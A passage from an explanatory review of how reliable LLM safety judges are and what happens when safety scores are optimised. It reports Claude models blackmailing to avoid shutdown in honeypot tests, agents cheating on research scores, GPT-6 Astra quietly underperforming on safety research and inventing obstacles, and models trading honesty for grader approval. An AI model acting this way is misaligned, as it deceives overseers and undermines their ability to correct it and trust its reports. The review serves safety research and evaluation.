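| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The judges agreed much more strongly on requests about violence than on requests for regulated advice. They agreed no more than chance on whether advice was safe. For helpfulness, raw agreement was about 90% in both groups, but alpha was 0.78 for violence and only 0.19 for advice, where the judges gave nearly every reply the same verdict.

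The judges seem to have applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, and its stated reason was that an AI shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges rated most of it safe. The judges also disagreed about the requests for advice, of which Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% safe and Gemma-3-27B only 13%. Gemma rated most of them potentially open to misuse. Some of this disagreement reflects a gap in the instructions, which told the judges to decide whether a reply was safe but didn't settle policy questions like these.

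The researchers also translated every request and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi to see whether a judge's verdicts changed with the language. On the safety of advice, Cohere's Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. If the first figure is the average agreement between pairs of languages, these figures imply that the judge gave its rarer verdict, presumably "unsafe", about 13 times in 1,800, and that a reply given this verdict in one language received it in another only about 10% of the time. The alpha is imprecise with so few unsafe verdicts, but the 98.7% is also weak evidence of reliability.

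Haiku's verdicts matched only 80.0% of the time across languages, yet its alpha was 0.58. It gave both verdicts often, so there were many more chances for them to differ between languages. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the replies, gave all the advice the same safety verdict in every language, so its alpha can't be calculated. Cultural sensitivity was the least reliable criterion across languages overall. The researchers read some of the verdicts and found that a judge sometimes checked whether a reply mentioned the user's culture and sometimes whether it stereotyped anyone.

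Gemini 2.5 Flash was also better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. In one case it rated the Hindi version of a reply unsafe for lacking warnings, but rated the English original safe even though that version lacked them too. This is a serious weakness for judging advice, where the danger is often a missing caution. One typical reply simply predicted a credit score of 700 to 750.

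In a final test, the judges scored ten rewordings of each reply to the 300 advice requests. Alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 for Command-A to 0.65 for Haiku. But some changes of verdict may have been correct, because the rewordings included a more enthusiastic version and a more cautious one. Cautious financial advice may be safer than the same advice stated with confidence.

The study had no human labels and measured only consistency, so when Haiku and the other judges disagreed, the results can't show which was right.

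### Accuracy on replies that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions collected 6,642 replies to harmful requests written to get past models' safety training. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They tested four safety classifiers, which are models trained to detect harmful text: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from the HarmBench test.

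On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, the classifiers' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply would not have helped much. For replies from one Llama model, JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, depending on how the researchers had produced the replies.

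The result depends heavily on how the researchers selected the replies. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy cases. Labelling every reply would have cost too much, since most were plain refusals.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 are suspicious enough that a first judge flags them. Half of the flagged replies are harmful. A classifier that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest will be right on about 95% of all replies, but only about 50% of the flagged ones. The 95% figure includes the obvious refusals, so it doesn't show how well the classifier performs on the flagged replies, where people need its help.

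The selection also means that the study can't estimate how many harmful replies the first judge missed. The labelling rule may have lowered the classifiers' measured accuracy, because people counted a reply as harmful if the model seemed willing to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A classifier that looks for usable information would label some of these replies harmless, and the study would count that as an error.

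All four classifiers date from 2024 and are much less capable than the judges in Petri, so the study doesn't show how well current judges would do on the same replies. Its finding about shared errors may apply more widely. When the other three classifiers were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too. For three of the four, accuracy on such replies fell to between 17% and 30%. On some kinds of request, the classifiers were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people, so adding more judges like them would have made a wrong verdict look more certain.

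### Studies that found good agreement

Other studies report much better results. Zhou and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one human annotator. Said and Sani compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two experts' labels on replies to harmful requests in English and Hausa. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) had two experts assess simulated counselling dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had also scored.

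| What the judge decided | Compared with | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | One annotator | 185 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Did it give usable harmful help? | One annotator | 185 | Not reported | 0.86 |
| Did it give usable harmful help? | A second LLM judge | 250 | 95.2% | 0.67 |
| Was the reply unsafe? | Two experts' labels | 270 | 86.7% | About 0.69 |
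| Was the counselling harmful? | Expert A | 91 | 86.8% | 0.33 |
| Was the counselling harmful? | Expert B | 90 | 80.0% | 0.39 |

(The kappa of 0.69 is a calculation from Said and Sani's error counts.)

The strongest results come from Zhou and colleagues, whose judge did almost as well on Chinese replies as on English ones. They included extra unsafe replies in their sample so that the judge had a reasonable number to find. But only one person annotated the replies, so we can't tell from the figures whether other people would have labelled the same replies unsafe.

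The 95.2% in the third row is the agreement rate between Claude and GPT-4o, with no human involved. One model judged 21 of the 250 replies unsafe and the other judged 19 unsafe. They disagreed on only 12 replies, so both must have judged the same 14 unsafe. That is just over half of the 26 replies that at least one of them flagged.

Said and Sani's judge and Lee and colleagues' judge had almost identical raw agreement with experts, at 86.7% and 86.8%, but the first judge's kappa was twice the second's. Lee and colleagues' judge was good at identifying harmful counselling but poor at recognising harmless counselling. Expert A considered 82 of 91 counselling dialogues harmful. The judge flagged 75 of these, but it also flagged 5 of the 9 that the expert considered harmless. Those 5 errors barely affected raw agreement because so few of the dialogues were harmless. By expert B's labels, the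 judge flagged 63 of 67 harmful dialogues and 14 of 23 harmless ones.

A low threshold is probably part of the cause. Lee and colleagues rate severity from 1 to 5 and count a score of 2, labelled "minimal concern", as harmful. They use the same threshold for their main results. MHSafeEval revises and repeats a test conversation up to five times, stopping once the judge flags it. If a judge flagged half of all harmless dialogues, independently each time, it would flag a safe counsellor at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. This makes the reported failure rates of 91% to nearly 100% hard to interpret, although the estimate of the judge's errors comes from very few harmless dialogues.

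A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of the counsellors' replies, depending on which model played the counsellor.

Published error rates can also be misleading. Said and Sani report a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but they divide the 26 harmful replies the judge missed by all 270 replies. Their precision figure implies that only about 195 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of those. Their false-positive rate of 3.7% also uses all 270 replies, of which the judge wrongly flagged 10. Only about 75 replies were harmless, so it wrongly flagged about 13% of those.

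These errors matter more when harmful replies are rarer. The judge's precision was 94.4% in a sample where nearly three quarters of the replies were harmful. If only 2% of replies were harmful, its precision would fall to about 12%, and it would label 15% of all replies harmful.

An automated judge can do well in ordinary use. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)*, tested a chatbot for Westminster City Council's website. GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, graded 118 conversations on seven criteria, as did two people. The model's ratings did not differ detectably from the human ratings on six criteria, including safety, toxicity and refusal, but they were much harsher on conciseness.

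However, Knights and colleagues compared only the overall level of the ratings, so a judge that flagged the right number of conversations but the wrong ones could have passed. The result shows that the judge was not generally too strict or too lenient on those six criteria, which is enough to estimate an average but not to decide which conversations a person should review.

### Tone, length and a judge's own family

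*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that adding an apologetic opening to a reply shifted safety judges' preferences by 98% in the most extreme case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* cites the same work as evidence that wordy phrasing makes safety verdicts inconsistent.

These biases weaken the case for trusting comparisons between models more than absolute scores. Suppose two models give the same risky advice about a medicine, but one usually apologises first. A judge swayed by the apology will rank that model as safer.

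Judges may also favour models from their own family. Said and Sani had GPT-4o check 150 of their Gemini judge's verdicts. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe and GPT-4o only 18%. Said and Sani call this a kinship bias. But if the 150 verdicts were divided equally among the three models they tested, the difference is only four replies (13 against 9), which is weak evidence of favouritism. GPT-4o might also be stricter about whatever was unusual in Gemini's replies.

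Lee and colleagues looked for the same bias and reported no sign of it. Their two judges agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. But agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient towards which model, so this test could easily have missed favouritism.

Bloom provides more direct evidence that models can favour themselves, at least when they know which work is theirs. In its self-preference test, a model picks the best of several options, one of which is labelled with its own name. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it had more time to reason, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Transcripts in a safety test don't usually name the model that produced them, so a judge would have to recognise its own family's style to favour it.

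Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a model family they aren't testing, which is why Zhou and colleagues used a Claude judge. Averaging over judges from three companies, as Petri 2.0 does, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If one judge gave its own family an extra 8 points, that family's average score would still rise by 2.7 points.

### What safety graders share with graders of tone

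People disagree about some safety criteria, as they do about tact. In the Westminster study, the two human graders agreed almost perfectly on toxicity and refusal (alpha of at least 0.97), but much less on whether the chatbot's messages contained anything risky (alpha of about 0.65). The two counselling experts also set very different standards, so no judge could match both.

A developer can often settle a disagreement about safety criteria by making a rule. This is harder for tact, because nobody has the authority to decide how gentle every difficult message should be. For example, a company can require its models to include a warning whenever they give financial advice. An automated grader can then look for the warning, which is much closer to a checkable task. The score becomes more reliable, but it now measures compliance with the rule, and a reply that includes the warning can still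 give financially ruinous advice.

Evaluators can also build a known answer into the test. In Bloom's sabotage test, researchers give the target a secret harmful task and tell the judge what it is, so the judge only has to check whether the target carried it out while appearing to work normally. To test for sycophancy, researchers can ask for the same assessment from users with opposite views and see whether the model changes its answer, although Bloom can't guarantee that the rest of the conversation stays the same. Both methods test what the model does instead of why it does it, but there is no equivalent test for the message to the colleague.

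Success with planted behaviour doesn't show how well a judge detects deception that a model comes up with on its own. In Bloom's test the judge is given the hidden task, but in ordinary use it would have to detect that there was one. Validating the judge on unplanted deception would require transcripts that people have correctly labelled as deceptive or mistaken, but people reading a transcript are also uncertain about what the model knew.

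## What happens when a safety score becomes the goal

Suppose a developer has an LLM judge for sycophancy whose scores match human ratings well on the current model. The developer could use those scores as rewards, training the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, or could keep the judge out of training, build fifty versions of the model from different data, and release the one with the best score. Either way, the final model's score is no longer an independent check, because the judge's mistakes helped to shape or select the model. A similar problem can arise even if the developer uses the judge for neither training nor selection. Long reinforcement learning may teach a model to predict what graders reward, and it may then behave well on a safety test only because it predicts that good behaviour will score well.

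### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Some of the most hopeful evidence comes from selecting training methods at scale by their safety scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training).

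For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. About three quarters of their 1,601 methods used the small model's own answers instead. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, nearly all used pairs of better and worse answers.

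The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, while its ordinary average would be 33%. This makes it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark.

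For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised. Some of these held-out tests were quite different from the originals. For example, the one for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) used an agent with tools. Others were closer, such as new games from the same power-seeking benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models did better in Petri's conversations on almost every failure. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise.

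In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed one. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

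### The best of 150 scores

Taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would on average be about 8 points too high. A new test removes this luck, because the winning method is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases involved re-running the same model in the hope of a better score.

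Adding more benchmarks doesn't correct an error that they all share. If every sycophancy benchmark rewards disagreeing with the user, a method that makes the model contrary will score well on all of them, including the held-out one. Petri's open-ended conversations are a more independent check, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged them and may consistently miss some problems.

One experiment suggests that the benchmarks and Petri measure different things. In it, two additional agents could use only methods that an LLM judge considered novel. Their best methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs, but in Petri's conversations the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A developer could not have predicted either difference from the benchmark scores alone.

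The search's winning methods also weakened some of the models' other abilities, despite a safeguard against this. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's performance on tests of general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. General knowledge scores mostly held steady, but the winning method for reward hacking lowered the maths score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

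No single drop was large enough to trigger a rejection, because with 200 test prompts the evaluator could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Together, the drops are hard to dismiss as chance, since if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times. Several of the ten share a starting model, so the true probability is somewhat higher. The agents' methods could lower instruction-following by several points without penalty, and many of the winning methods did.

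Chen and colleagues also tested this on a leading model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

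The 65% is a striking result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the held-out results for the small models. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is the highest of many attempts, selected using the same test that produced the score.

An earlier experiment shows that a high score may not carry over to other tasks or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Their best method scored 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, while their second-best made coding worse. When Anthropic tried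 the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

Anthropic suspects the agents exploited quirks of the models and datasets they had. Some agents also gamed the score. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Anthropic disqualified that entry.

In the study of ten failures, the agents could improve only what the benchmarks measured. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The capability tests would not have detected any harm to qualities such as tone.

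### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also train a model on situations that resemble a safety test. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data using three "honeypot" tests, which give the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

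The first dataset contained about 10,000 scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. An LLM judge removed responses in which the model misbehaved. For a second version, the researchers instructed the model to reason about its ethics while generating responses, then removed those instructions before training. In a third dataset, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the honeypot tests after each kind of training.

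| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, model also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the bottom two rows have the same score, but their results differed on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases brought no improvement on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

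Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on cases resembling a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero. In situations very unlike those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had no such training. The test could no longer distinguish the two models.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Neither resembled the tests, but together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had started from an earlier stage of training. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

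One explanation is that the model had been falling back on the behaviour of AI characters in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the character it had learned to play. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs could change how the model predicts AI characters in general will behave, whereas training on another few thousand examples of refusing to blackmail would teach it only about blackmail.

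The advice data may have worked because it taught the model reasons, as the title suggests, but the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answers' quality. Claude rewrote every answer in that data to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers also compared many datasets on the honeypot tests, so they chose the best ones partly by their scores on these tests, even though the advice data didn't resemble them. The separate audit is better evidence, but it covers a limited range of scenarios and, like the honeypots, is Anthropic's own.

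In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models with identical alignment training adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A high score on cases like the training examples is therefore weak evidence of which values a model will apply elsewhere.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but Lindsey works closely with Anthropic's models and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. The two views are compatible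 because some datasets generalise well, but a developer can't tell which ones from the score the training was meant to improve.

### An auditor that learned to raise false alarms

All this training used selected examples. Using an audit score directly as a reward puts more pressure on the grader, and in one experiment the grader failed. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They first rewarded it with a Petri-derived score for how concerning the target's behaviour was, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward based on hidden behaviours they had planted in the targets, but this failed too, and the auditor stated conclusions it had not established.

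Comparisons worked better. Rosu and Wang had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and devoted half of the training to avoiding false positives. The auditor then matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%.

The experiment trained the auditor, not the model under investigation. A developer who rewarded a model for looking harmless to Petri would push the score in the opposite direction, which might produce concealed misbehaviour instead of false alarms. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the related risk that penalising only the cheating a monitor detects will teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

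### Teaching a model that its grader and its developer disagree

A model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimises for doing the task properly whenever the grader rewards proper work. Researchers can tell them apart only when the two goals conflict. In one test, a late version of an OpenAI model answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with a stray note implying a grader would reward even ones.

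Telling a model what its grader rewards is an unreliable way to test for reward-seeking, because the model may treat the information as a trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They wrote fictional papers, news articles and textbooks about what graders and other authorities prefer, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions.

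The simplest experiment uses a conflict over Python style. One copy of the model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using list comprehensions minus the second's. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the graders' favour. A model that followed neither preference would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the leaders' preference would have a negative gap.

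Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one long reinforcement-learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the gaps stayed small and changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

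The researchers then taught the models either that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved about the same either way, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had been taught the grader rewarded.

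If a released model behaved like this, it could do well on an honesty test only because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. It would get the same score as a model that is honest everywhere, and a more accurate grader would not distinguish them, since both were honest during the test.

The measure does seem to detect a preference for graders. The gap was 33 points in the ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that researchers had trained to cheat. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, each model's largest gap on short Python tasks was for the authority it had been trained to please. But a positive gap doesn't prove that a model cheats, since the ordinary gpt-oss-120b had one too.

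The o3 result also comes from one run without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Later versions might also have absorbed documents about graders more readily because they had much more experience of grading by then. The small gaps between other authorities don't rule this out. The experiment shows what a model does after training on documents about a conflict, so it doesn't directly measure how often a grader's preferences determine the model's ordinary behaviour.

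vigji (2026) made an early attempt to repeat the finding in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so this doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it suggests that such training won't always make a model seek reward.

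### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe how training spreads habits that merely accompany high scores. For a trait that anyone can identify from the answer alone, it says

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's suggestion. If an update makes each of those answers 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5, or 0.05. The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 50% to 55%.

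Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model became extremely sycophantic, following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

The formula closely tracked the change, but it holds for any update, so it doesn't explain why some answers became more likely. In this experiment, a model too weak to do the arithmetic could get more reward by agreeing with the user, because the user's suggestion was right at least 50% of the time and a guess among four options is right only 25% of the time. A stronger model might have learned the arithmetic instead.

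### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The same approach might explain why later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

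Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced by all 1,000 if they all use that kind of task, but by only about 10 if they are spread evenly over 100 kinds. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, can be reinforced by every update in both cases, so variety gives it an advantage over narrow tricks. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

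Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't by itself favour seeking reward over doing the job properly, because honest effort also works on every kind of task. Reward-seeking could gain an advantage only by either scoring better than honest effort on enough tasks or being easier to learn. Whether it scores better depends on how often the graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. A toy model can show that reward-seeking can win, but finding out whether it does in a leading model requires varying the training tasks while keeping everything else the same.

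Kutasov and colleagues found that their model improved faster on honeypot tests when they added unused tools and more varied instructions to its safety training. This result doesn't contradict the prediction, because they trained on harmful requests, where the grader's preferences were probably close to what the developers wanted. The result doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that had learned to seek reward might also do well on a honeypot test.

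Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model might pursue reward on the current task, but that several related motives are about as plausible. For instance, a model could try to be the version that its developers choose to release. It would then have a reason to do well on safety tests even if the developers had kept those tests out of training.

### Worse work on safety research

Even the most capable judge can't recognise some bad behaviour from a single transcript. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on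 making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The model left most items unfinished in both versions, so an incomplete safety task did not look unusual. The problem shows only in a comparison of the two, where the model completed over a third less of the safety version. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 16% requires about 490 graded items of each kind, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

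Task difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap on safety tasks, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not found the exact cause, so this isn't clear evidence that the model was pursuing a score.

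The finding matters for the kind of automated safety research Chen and colleagues describe, which relies on agents doing their best. Their benchmarks measure how good a proposed method is, but not whether the agent could have found a better one. If an agent held back, its developers would see a disappointing score and might conclude that the problem was hard.

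## Correcting automated safety scores with human labels and independent checks

Developers can correct an LLM judge's score by having people label some of the transcripts, estimating how often the judge is wrong, and adjusting the overall rate. The corrected rate estimates what people would have found if they had read every transcript. It leaves out bad behaviour that people also miss, such as GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research, and it can't show how a model behaves outside tests.

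### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The simplest correction comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good transcripts it passes. If t is the true rate of bad transcripts, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

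The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of transcripts as deceptive, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In 1,000 transcripts, the judge flags 21 of the 26 deceptive ones and 29 of the 974 honest ones, so only about 42% of its flags are correct. The table shows how the result changes with specificity if the judge still flags 5%.

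| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 81% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 62% |
| 97% | 2.6% | 42% |
| 96% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

At 95% specificity, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Developers therefore need to know the specificity very precisely when the behaviour is rare. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 100 transcripts that people labelled honest, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%, so the true rate of deception could be anything from zero to about 5%.

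Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 1,800 labelled honest transcripts. People could match that precision without the judge by reading about 970 random transcripts and counting the deceptive ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the correction beats this direct count only when the judge is accurate and the rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

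In one of their examples, about 200 labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. An interval that wide may be enough for a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time, but it is useless for one that occurs 2.6% of the time. Calibration samples are often as small as this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews, using a specificity estimated from 94 labelled pairs, on which the model made three errors.

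### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample, and the judge scores every transcript. A later version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

h + λ(F − f)

where h is the rate that people find in the sample, f is the judge's flagged rate in the same sample, F is its flagged rate across all transcripts, and λ is the weight given to the judge.

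Suppose people find deception in 15 (3%) of 500 transcripts drawn at random from a set of 10,000. The automated judge flags 6% of that sample but only 5% of the full set. The sample seems to contain a larger share of suspicious transcripts than the full set, so 3% is probably slightly too high. The correction multiplies the one-point difference by λ and subtracts the result from 3%. With a λ of about 0.4, which suits this judge, the estimate falls to 2.6%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 3%.

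Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many ordinary human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here people label n of the N transcripts, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and 2.6% of transcripts are deceptive, ρ² is about 0.32. Combining 500 human labels with the judge's verdicts then gives an estimate as precise as about 714 human labels would alone. If half the transcripts were deceptive, ρ² would be 0.61 and the equivalent number would be about 1,190. The judge adds less information about rare behaviour because more of its flags are false alarms.

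Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and his software does not report results with fewer than 15. These label minimums are much too low for rare behaviour. If 2.6% of transcripts contain deception, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of containing none.

On subjective questions, an automated judge may add very little to human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If each side wins about half the time, the squared correlation (ρ²) between the model's choices and people's is about 0.13.

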